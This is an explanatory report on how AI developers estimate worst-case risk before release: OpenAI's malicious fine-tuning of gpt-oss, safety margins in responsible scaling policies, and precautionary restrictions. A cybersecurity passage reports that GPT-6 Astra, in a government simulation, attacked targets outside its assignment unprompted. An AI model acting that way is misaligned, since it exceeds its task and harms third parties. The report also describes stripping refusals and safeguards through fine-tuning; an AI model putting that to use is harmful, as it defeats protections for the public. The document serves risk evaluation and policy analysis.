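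A model's size can move a job from one row to the next, as the FAR.AI study found. The researchers had a single machine with eight H100s, which are expensive Nvidia chips for AI work. On that machine, their software could alter models of up to about 300 billion weights. The 405-billion-weight model did not fit, so they had to write separate code that worked on a compressed copy, and even then they could use only one of their two ways of removing safeguards. A skilled developer with one ordinary graphics card would not have got nearly that far.

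They did get it to work, though, and such obstacles tend to shrink. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) surveys research that makes fine-tuning cheaper. One technique cut the memory required 15-fold. People can also pool their computers. In one experiment, training a model across scattered computers took only 1.7 to 3.5 times as long as in a data centre, even though the connections were 100 times slower. People can also train separate copies of a model for different skills and combine the results, although Chan and colleagues call this highly speculative at large scale. Several skilled developers working together could therefore do some of what the table lists as needing a professional team. The same savings help people who build defences. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain which side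 gains more, but they argue that on balance cheaper fine-tuning makes attacks by small groups easier.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes that developers write down which threat actor they are considering before they run any tests, much as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. Otherwise a developer could respond to a worrying result by deciding that the tester had been unrealistically capable, or accept a reassuring result without asking whether a better-funded team would have done more.

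### What a failed attempt shows

The most direct test of whether a capability is cheap to finish is to try to finish it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If a team reaches the threshold for $200,000, then finishing costs at most $200,000, but a failed attempt is much harder to interpret.

Let K(b) be the highest level of capability that anyone could reach with a budget of b, and let k be the level that the testers reached with the same budget. Then k is a lower bound on K(b). K(b) can easily be higher, because someone else may have better data, know a better training method or make better choices. So K(b) can be above the threshold even when k is below it.

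In cybersecurity research, a common way to estimate what an attacker could achieve is to run the same agent many times and count an exercise as solved if any run succeeds. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* reports that even basic refinement of the agent's instructions can achieve more than repeated runs. Testers who only repeated their runs would have underestimated an attacker with no more money and little more skill than they had.

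Simulated tampering, in which testers modify the model directly, gives a lower bound on the worst case, though usually a higher one than testers get by only asking the model questions. Tse and colleagues write that it provides "tighter upper bounds" than ordinary tests, but the result would be an upper bound only if no later attacker could do better. That becomes less likely over time, because K(b) rises as methods improve, whereas k is fixed on the day of the test. Davidson and colleagues recommend treating any measurement of dangerous capability as a lower bound for this reason.

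A failed attempt to finish a capability is evidence that it can't be done within a given budget, and a better attempt gives stronger evidence. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody could finish the capability within a certain budget. If its testers would succeed 70% of the time when the capability can be finished within that budget, their failure should lower the estimate to 0.15 / 0.65, or about 23%. If they would succeed only 20% of the time, their failure should lower it only to about 44%. Failures by five independent teams with the 70% success rate would bring it well below 1%. Real teams are not independent, since they read the same papers and use the same public data, so the fifth failure is much weaker evidence than the first.

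How the score changed during the attempt also matters. If it was still rising when the budget ran out, a somewhat larger budget might well have reached the threshold. The failure is better evidence that much work is left if the score had levelled off long before then and other methods had levelled off at about the same score.

AI companies can also give their testers more resources than the actor they are worried about would have. If a professional team fails with $5 million, it becomes less likely that a skilled developer could succeed with $50,000. This works better for money, computing and engineering skill, which an AI company has in abundance, than for data. A government weapons programme may hold decades of unpublished laboratory results, and a company that has never seen them can't find out what a model would learn from them.

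## Training a model to be dangerous before releasing it: OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, named for their approximate sizes in billions of weights. They were the first language models whose weights OpenAI had published since GPT-2 (Fortune, 2025). Before the release, OpenAI's researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it, and the results helped the company decide to go ahead.

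### What the usual tests left out

Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly estimated possible harm by reporting how often a model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's researchers describe a key flaw in this method: developers test the version they release, but a determined attacker would use an altered one.

Gryphon Free Response, one of the biology tests, shows how misleading the released version's score can be. The test requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score roughly 20%. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After the researchers retrained it, it scored above the experts.

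The researchers called their method malicious fine-tuning. They first trained the model to stop refusing, then to get better at the dangerous subject. They wanted to know how the result would compare with models people could already use, and how easily someone else could achieve the same improvement after the release.

OpenAI imagined an attacker who understands machine learning, has good training software, can collect specialist data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. It assumed that this attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The budget limit alone would not guarantee this, because training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost $4.2 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour, also a seven-figure sum. So the imagined attacker differs from a developer mainly in expertise and data.

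A test like this creates the kind of dangerous model it is meant to guard against. OpenAI did not release the altered models, and the researchers described the training only in outline to avoid helping anyone repeat it.

### Which capabilities the researchers tested

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that defines the "High" threshold, tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). In biology, a model counts as High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had recently treated ChatGPT Agent, one of its hosted products, as High in biology.

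The researchers applied malicious fine-tuning in biology and cybersecurity but not in self-improvement. To reach High in self-improvement, a model would have to help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The researchers thought gpt-oss was not close to that level and that incremental fine-tuning was unlikely to close the gap. They expected little hidden ability because the model had already been trained on many software and research tasks. They still ran the self-improvement tests on the released model and on a version without refusals. In one test, where a model must reproduce code changes made by OpenAI's own staff, gpt-oss scored only two percentage points below o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model.

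Leaving out self-improvement was probably reasonable, but it means OpenAI predicted the effect of further training in that area instead of measuring it. Relying on the same prediction would be much riskier if a later model came closer to the threshold.

The researchers compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's hosted model o3 and with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker might get from o3 by bypassing its safeguards.

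Most of the biology tests used harmless tasks, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure, as stand-ins for dangerous work. The cybersecurity tests were capture-the-flag exercises and "cyber ranges", which are practice networks where a model must plan and carry out a whole attack. The table combines results from the research paper and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

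| Evaluation | Task | Human baseline | gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the baseline, below o3 |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is seldom written down | 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile, 80% for the experts' consensus | Between the two, about level with o3 |
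| ProtocolQA | Finding the error in a published lab procedure | 42% for the median expert, 54% for a stronger baseline | Below both, below o3 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding the error in an unpublished lab procedure | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Below the baseline, below o3 |
| Professional capture the flag | Breaking into practice systems | Not measured | 3 percentage points below o3 |
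| Cyber range, without hints | A complete attack on a practice network | Not measured | 0%, the same as o3 |

The two documents report results for slightly different versions of the model, so their figures do not match exactly. On Tacit Knowledge, for example, the altered gpt-oss scores one point above o3 in the paper but below o3 in the model card.

### Where the improvement came from

Training improved the model's performance in biology a good deal, mostly by removing refusals and teaching it to use a web browser better. An attacker would therefore mostly be uncovering what the model already knew and connecting it to a tool. The researchers also trained it further to find errors in laboratory procedures, its weakest skill compared with human experts, but it still scored below the expert baseline.

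The altered model was generally the most capable of the open-weight models in biology, though often not by much. It was about level with Kimi K2 on Tacit Knowledge and slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 on ProtocolQA. On Gryphon Free Response, the differences between it and all three competing models were within the margin of error. It was clearly ahead on TroubleshootingBench, but so was gpt-oss before the extra training. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the altered model scored about the same as o3 on these tests and 3 to 5 percentage points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

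The researchers gave the malicious training only to gpt-oss. An attacker could train the Chinese models the same way, so their scores without it understate the worst case for them and make the altered gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. When the researchers compared the released gpt-oss with its rivals, all without a browser, another open-weight model scored at or near its level on most of the tests.

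In cybersecurity, the training made little difference. The original model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing rarely helped. Specialised training raised the score on professional challenges by less than the margin of error. The model tended to manage its time badly, misuse its tools and give up on promising approaches. These are general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks, and gpt-oss had already trained extensively on such tasks.

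The researchers tried several other ways to raise the cybersecurity scores, and none added more than four percentage points. They also considered an attacker who tries again after each failure. They estimated, by extrapolating from their results, that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching for flaws in a private copy of a program, but probably not for an intruder on a live network.

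### The release decision as a rule

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area, even with strong fine-tuning. The company also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, and concluded that it would not. These two questions suggest a rule:

Release the weights only if

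- **Threshold test:** the model stays below High after a serious attempt to finish the dangerous capability, and
- **Comparison test:** the model does not add much to what people can already do with open-weight models.

OpenAI did not publish a rule in this form. Its researchers say the company decides risk levels holistically, also considering threat models and available safeguards. But the two tests fit the reasons OpenAI gave, and gpt-oss passed both.

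To handle a nearly complete capability, Tse and colleagues would set a lower threshold for open-weight models as released. OpenAI kept the threshold it used for hosted models but measured the capability after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning can raise a score by 15 points, for example, requiring the fine-tuned model to stay below 60 amounts to requiring the released model to stay below 45. OpenAI's approach has the advantage of basing the allowance for later work on an experiment with the model in question, but the allowance is too small if others can raise the capability further than the experiment did.

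The threshold test for gpt-oss relied heavily on comparison with o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, and the altered gpt-oss generally did worse, so it should be below High too. This argument is sound only if OpenAI classified o3 correctly and the tests measured the abilities that matter. It is also little help in judging how far below the threshold gpt-oss was. In cybersecurity the distance was probably large, since no model could complete a practice attack without hints. In biology, o3 had already beaten the experts on several tests, so doing slightly worse than o3 did not leave a wide margin.

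The comparison test measures marginal risk, so its result depends on timing. OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the work, and OpenAI concluded that they were capable enough that gpt-oss would not add much. The same model would have looked like a larger advance a few weeks earlier. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel object that this ties the release decision to "a moving target".

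OpenAI's researchers saw a related danger in relying on comparison alone. If every new open-weight model scored two points above the last, each developer could truthfully claim to have added little, but ten releases would raise the score by 20 points. The researchers therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well, so that a series of small increases does not take open-weight models past the High threshold. Developers can do this with the threshold test if they apply it even after a rival has released something similar. It is not clear what OpenAI would have done with a model that failed one test and passed the other.

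The abstract of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* previously said that the results had contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. In the 2026 version, it says instead that the results led the researchers to believe the additional harm from releasing the model was limited.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine its method before the release: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR (2025) published an account of its review that October.

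METR's task was to check whether the method could show that a malicious actor might fine-tune gpt-oss-120b past the High threshold. OpenAI gave it an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial of the method on o4-mini. METR and the other reviewers then questioned the researchers in a meeting. OpenAI then ran the experiments on gpt-oss itself, taking the reviewers' recommendations into account.

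OpenAI would consider a recommendation only if it concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the tests or the attempt to bring out dangerous abilities, and could be carried out within 14 business days using data OpenAI could get. METR did not assess the model's capabilities as a whole and gave no opinion on whether OpenAI should release the weights.

The review also left out an actor with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as METR's example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the new weights. This is a serious omission because one such release would spare every later user the cost of the training. OpenAI's seven-figure budget may have been generous for a criminal group working alone but too small for a company with commercial reasons to improve the model.

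METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. In response to the urgent ones, OpenAI made these changes:

- It reran every model on a corrected version of ProtocolQA, since the earlier version had overestimated performance.
- It added training material that more closely resembled ProtocolQA.
- It showed how performance on one of the biology tests changed as the model used more computing power per question.
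- It spelled out what computing power, expertise and data it assumed the attacker to have.
- It reported results for a version trained only to stop refusing, which helps to separate unwillingness from inability.

The remaining urgent request was for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, and METR considers that OpenAI only partly met it. OpenAI explained why it used ProtocolQA but did not publish the score at which a model counts as High. When METR raised this again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them or the reasons for them.

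The classification may have depended on a single test, ProtocolQA. At the time of the review, o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of the four biology evaluations, but not on ProtocolQA. METR concluded that ProtocolQA seemed especially important to whether OpenAI would call a model High. One outside recommendation was to drop the test from the criteria because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI refused, saying this would leave a major gap. It added TroubleshootingBench, on which o3 and the altered gpt-oss also fell short of the experts, so the conclusion no longer depended on ProtocolQA alone. Outsiders still can't check how close gpt-oss came to the threshold, because OpenAI has not disclosed it.

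OpenAI reported acting on 11 of the three reviewers' 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered urgent. It said it had adopted 9 of METR's 17, while METR counted 8. OpenAI did not fully adopt a recommendation to have the model generate several candidate answers and pick the best one in every evaluation. It had tried this in some of the cybersecurity tests and expected little gain elsewhere.

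METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR says it did not change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. The outside reviewers improved the experiment considerably but had no say in the release. Petropoulos and his co-authors complain that OpenAI decided "without external oversight", which is right about who made the decision but goes too far if it means that no outsider looked at the work.

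### One team's best effort

The threshold test relies on the assumption that if OpenAI's researchers could not bring gpt-oss to High, others probably can't either. This assumption has some support. The researchers used OpenAI's own training methods, which few attackers could match in 2025. In one biology test, they had the model answer each question many times and took the most common answer, but the score did not rise. This suggests using more computing power this way would not have been enough to reach High.

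But their result is only a lower bound on what someone could achieve, and they name several ways another team might do better. Their training data was fairly small and left out some skills, including attacks on previously unknown flaws in real software. They connected the model to simple tools, although other research had found that more elaborate systems, in which agents divide the work, perform better. OpenAI had also filtered some hazardous biological material out of the original training data. The researchers did not try putting it back, and they acknowledge that doing so might have helped more than the training they chose.

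The researchers described the attacker's budget, but OpenAI deferred estimating the cost of malicious fine-tuning to later work. The results suggest that about a million dollars or more of computing power was not enough to complete the dangerous capability in 2025. They do not show whether three times as much would have been enough, or how quickly the necessary sum will fall.

The result also becomes weaker as training methods and tools improve. Newer models have already surpassed the ones OpenAI used for comparison. In 2025, OpenAI judged every model it had evaluated to be well below High in cybersecurity. By August 2026, it had rated its hosted model GPT-5.6 Sol as High, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (2026). This shows how quickly a capability that seemed distant can arrive, though it does not by itself make gpt-oss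 more dangerous. OpenAI's researchers expected that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

OpenAI could repeat the test on gpt-oss with newer methods. If the model proved more dangerous than in the first test, it would be too late to stop the release, but the result could alert defenders and help other developers decide how much margin to leave for improvements after release. A developer that wants its original result to remain valid for, say, two years has to require a larger margin below the threshold at release.

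### Later tests and altered copies

Developers did not adopt the test as a standard straight away. Petropoulos and his co-authors report that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable evaluations. By 2026 at least one Chinese developer supported the idea. In the framework that Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI, Tse and colleagues call for developers to treat worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning as "a necessary step" before releasing open weights. Developers still decide for themselves how to measure safety and what to publish, and a 2026 commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point notes that they are not obliged to release the results.

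Outside researchers have applied similar methods to models that work with biological data instead of ordinary language. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* studies Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences whose developers had left certain viral data out of its training. Fine-tuning the model on data of that kind made it better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen. Scale AI has described a broader set of such tests, called BioRiskEval, for open-weight biological models. Both efforts examined models whose weights were already public, so their results can only inform later releases.

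Petropoulos and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed have appeared since its release. OpenAI's researchers had expected this and included removing refusals in their test, so these copies are not evidence that the test failed. People have done the easier part of what OpenAI simulated, and anyone can now download the result. OpenAI has no reliable way to find out whether somebody has also done the harder part, training the model in a dangerous subject.

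OpenAI has also used further training for protection, turning both sizes of gpt-oss into gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models for safety classification. Companies can adapt them to their own rules and run them on their own systems, according to heise online's *OpenAI Releases New Open-Weight Reasoning Model*.

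## Safety margins for hosted models that may be close to a threshold

OpenAI had one chance to decide whether gpt-oss was far enough below its threshold, because it could not take the weights back after releasing them. The developer of a hosted model can test again every few months and change what it lets users do, but it still has reasons to act before the model reaches a threshold. The model may improve between tests, and someone could steal the weights. A developer that waits until it detects a dangerous ability to start building stronger safeguards may also go months without them.

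### Warning tests and room for progress

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) was an early policy that dealt with this problem. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. An ASL-2 model showed early signs of dangerous abilities. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or succeed at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help.

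The definition of ASL-3 already covered some nearly complete capabilities. A model qualified if it had either of the level's two defining capabilities immediately, or could gain one through further work, such as fine-tuning, better prompts or added tools, for less than 1% of its training cost. Anthropic observed that this budget would almost certainly be enough to remove trained refusals, so refusals were likely irrelevant to a model's level.

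For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the limit would have been $10 million, which few attackers could spend. A percentage is easy to apply, but it ties the limit to the developer's spending rather than to what an attacker could spend.

In the first of the policy's three steps, Anthropic designed warning tests that a model would trigger at a somewhat lower level of ability than the one that worried it. Anthropic could begin with a test that was easy to run, such as multiple-choice questions, and run a more thorough one only if the model did well.

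It then allowed for progress until the next test. Anthropic measured this progress in effective compute, which, like compute-equivalent gain, expresses an improvement as the extra computing power that would have produced it. The company committed to testing again whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, even during training, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed for a sixfold safety margin between the warning and the level of concern, so that training could continue while the tests ran.

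The last step set out what Anthropic would do after a warning. If the security measures for the next level were ready, it could continue training. Otherwise it had to pause and investigate. If the test had proved too cautious and the model was not close to the next level, Anthropic could replace the test and continue training. If the model was close, training had to wait for the security measures. If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

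### A margin in numbers

Suppose that a warning test triggers at an effective compute of 100 units and the dangerous ability appears at 600. The worst case is a model that scores just under the warning and then improves as much as the schedule allows before anyone tests it again. The margin must be at least

M = c × gᵐ

Here c is the factor by which effective compute grows between tests, g is the monthly improvement factor from better fine-tuning and tools, and m is the number of months between tests. Anthropic's schedule sets c at 4 and m at 3. Nobody knows g, so let it be 1.1, a 10% improvement each month.

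A model at 99 units passes the first test. Training can bring it to 396 units before the next test, and three months of better methods raise that to about 527. The required margin is 4 × 1.1³, or about 5.3, so a margin of 6 is enough. If the developer waits six months instead of three, the model could reach about 702 units, well past the danger point, and the required margin would be about 7.1.

The calculation also assumes that the testers bring out everything the model can do. If an attacker's methods are worth 1.5 times as much as the testers', the model at 527 units is effectively at about 790 for that attacker. A single new technique could have a larger effect, since many of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had gains above 5. A sixfold margin is therefore reasonable protection against steady progress, but not against weak testing or a sudden advance.

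### From warnings to a burden of proof

Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin in October 2024 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluation was not mature enough to say precisely how large the margin should be. The example assumed a danger point of 600 units. A real developer would have to work out how much computing separates a good score on a biology quiz from the ability to help a novice make a weapon, and it has no reliable way to do that.

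By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a full assessment once a model's effective compute had grown fourfold or six months of improvements in elicitation, such as fine-tuning and tools, had accumulated. Anthropic measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no better measure. It had lengthened the interval from three months to six because frequent testing left its teams too little time to test thoroughly.

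To pass the assessment, Anthropic had to show four things:

- It had identified the most likely and serious ways that people could misuse the model.
- Its tests gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills.
- Researchers with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's could not get useful help from a version without safeguards.
- Informal forecasts covered how much the results might improve before the next assessment.

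Anthropic also included some safety margin in case the model was stolen or was modified through Anthropic's own fine-tuning products in the months after testing, though it admitted these effects were very difficult to estimate.

If Anthropic could not make this case, it would act as though the model had passed the threshold. The 2023 policy required action when a test gave a warning, whereas the 2025 policy required it when the evidence of safety was not good enough, even if no test had shown danger. Anthropic expected that, for a substantial period, it might have models that it could not clear even though they were not demonstrably close to a threshold.

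Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, kept the ASL-3 protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic promised to maintain or improve those protections. The new version dropped the fourfold and six-month triggers and the explicit rule for doubtful results. Instead, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it explains why it thinks a model has or has not crossed a threshold and whether the benefits justify the risk.

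*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. In version 3.0, the firm commitments to delay apply mainly when Anthropic has a significant lead or all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures. The critic Nathan Calvin described this as abandoning unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, in an exchange recounted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic has since added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, which is weaker than a promise to pause.

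### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The company runs early-warning tests with an alert threshold below each level, so an alert does not mean the model has reached the level. An alert leads to closer assessment and a plan for stronger safeguards.

The first version of the framework set a goal of retesting after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. With the 10% monthly improvement assumed above, that schedule would require a margin of about 8. Google DeepMind said it wanted an adequate margin but did not give a figure.

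OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, relies more on judgement. OpenAI decides in advance which scores indicate that a model may have reached a threshold, and can then study the model in more depth. Its Safety Advisory Group then considers all the evidence. A model at the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the higher Critical threshold also needs them during development.

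This system sets no fixed distance from the threshold, so any margin depends on how the group treats doubtful evidence. In practice, OpenAI has often applied the stricter category when it could not rule out that a model belonged there, much as Anthropic did in 2025.

### Biology: Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for biological and other such weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. In a small trial described in the model's system card, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans written with the model's help scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for plans written with only the internet. The difference is large, but someone with a good plan would still be far from having a weapon.

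Anthropic released the model to the public with a narrow restriction, using filters on requests and answers to block dangerous material about these weapons. It also tightened security around the weights. Anthropic (2026) later judged that the cost of these measures had been reasonable.

Later evidence did not settle whether the precaution was necessary. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the biology tests that are quick to run. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high.

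Anthropic also supported a randomised trial in a real laboratory, in which 153 novices attempted tasks related to producing a virus. About 5% of those with AI models from mid-2025 completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet. However, the AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, and so few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. Anthropic considers the results ambiguous and points out that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

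OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and use software on a person's behalf. The company treated the product as High, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Automated monitors checked conversations about biology and could block answers, and OpenAI could suspend accounts. The company released GPT-5 under the same precaution a month later, again without definitive evidence.

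These two decisions and a similar one at Google DeepMind are the three that Bengio and colleagues describe as precautionary. No later test has clearly proved any of them right or wrong.

### Cybersecurity: GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, which writes and runs software, became the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. High in this area means roughly that a model could automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate finding and exploiting serious flaws. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) presents the classification as a precaution, because OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. The company released the model with additional monitoring and set up a programme that gave vetted security professionals fuller access.

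The clearest later evidence came from more capable models. By August, OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High and was worried about Critical. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit severe unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. Restricting public access alone would not have been enough, because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against Critical risks during development.

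On 1 September, less than four weeks later, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached Critical. It began a limited release on 3 September. The version for the general public refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of the model with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. In a simulation, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked, by tampering with software that others would install. It completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is weak evidence of what ordinary users can do, because their version has the filters. But it supports the decision to restrict the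 underlying model, because Astra could carry out these attacks and did not stay within its task.

### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and did not offer the model to the public. It reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system and web browser. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had a similar tool.

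Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of what it had seen the model do, not because of an uncertain result of the kind that the 2025 policy covered. Its policy at the time had thresholds for weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but none for cybersecurity. The 2025 version had listed cyber operations only as an area to watch, and had suggested that a capable model might need phased release.

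Outside tests supported the claim that Mythos Preview was unusually capable. The AI Security Institute found that it could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed the attack. The network had no active defenders, so a real one might have been harder to attack. METR estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, but it regards measurements above that length as unreliable with its current tasks. A developer cannot keep a measured safety margin when its best models are at the limit of what the tests can reliably measure.

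Researchers later reproduced some of the Mythos findings with smaller models, so it is disputed how much time the restriction gained for defenders. Anthropic then announced that it would extend Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has cited the delay of Mythos as an example of Anthropic acting on its safety concerns, and thezvi agrees that the steps Amodei listed cost the company substantially.

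### Acting on a forecast

In November 2026 Anthropic applied a threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research before it believed that any current model had met it. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold can be met if the company observes or expects AI to make two years of normal progress in one, plausibly in large part because of automation. If models' effective compute normally grows 9-fold each year, it would have to grow 81-fold in a year.

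Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to tell investors about the threshold. According to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian news report, the company warned in its filing on 2 November that it might be approaching the threshold, then said on 10 November that it had met it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the second filing, which based the decision on future models and the overall rate of progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said that this model had not met the threshold, although it was uncertain.

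A margin based on a forecast gives a company more time to prepare, but outsiders can check less of the evidence for it. They can rerun a test on an existing model, while a disagreement about future models may depend on whose forecast they trust.

Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted to meet higher safety and security standards first, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei, the chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that safety depends partly on whether developers will hold a model back when something looks wrong, and in this case he was willing to wait before anything did.

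### Is it fair to restrict a model out of ignorance?

A critic can reasonably object that "we could not rule it out" describes the limits of the tests rather than the model. Under such a rule, poor tests lead to more restrictions, and a developer could restrict a harmless model indefinitely because nobody has found a way to prove it harmless. The problem gets worse as models improve, because once they all pass the easy tests, those tests can no longer rule out dangerous capabilities in any of them, and harder tests may take longer to complete than a model stays in use.

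The biology cases support this objection. In February 2026, about nine months after Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections, it still could not say whether its models had definitely crossed the threshold. It calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and concedes that its uncertainty is a weak argument for asking other companies or governments to act. A developer may choose to be cautious with its own model on evidence too weak to justify forcing a competitor to do the same.

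The usual reply is that a developer can widen access to a hosted model later, but cannot undo the harm from releasing it too early. If the precaution turns out to be unnecessary, users lose some months of access to part of what the model can do. For Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, most users lost very little, since the filters covered a small range of subjects. The loss was much greater with Mythos Preview, because nobody outside Project Glasswing could use the model at all. The extension of that programme shows that a developer can widen access, at least to selected organisations.

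The reply works better for cybersecurity than for biology. Testers can run simulated attacks in days, and OpenAI resolved its doubt about Astra in under a month. Laboratory trials in biology take months, and developers have a new model to test before the results arrive. A temporary precaution may therefore become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed the company to lower a model's safety level if defences improved or dangerous information became more widely available from other sources. Rival language models did not count as sources, since each company could then use the others' releases to justify its own. A developer could also set a date for retesting and state in advance which result would lift the restriction. These commitments would oblige the developer to keep looking for a better test, though they would not make a doubtful one more informative.

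## Release rules written by open-weight developers

A developer that publishes weights has to settle its doubts before release, because it cannot restrict the model at first and widen access later, as the developer of a hosted model can. The Chinese companies behind many leading open-weight models long disclosed little about how they settled such doubts. According to South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks', source says*, which relied on one unnamed person, DeepSeek was already testing its models for severe risks in 2025, but Chinese companies did not announce such results. A Bulgarian news report, *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, cites an October 2026 count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, in which only 3.6%, or about 31, of 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers had published safety test results.

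Z.AI and Concordia AI published their framework in November 2026, and DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on 3 December. DeepSeek and Z.AI want to keep releasing weights but now accept that some models may be too dangerous to publish.

### DeepSeek's three levels

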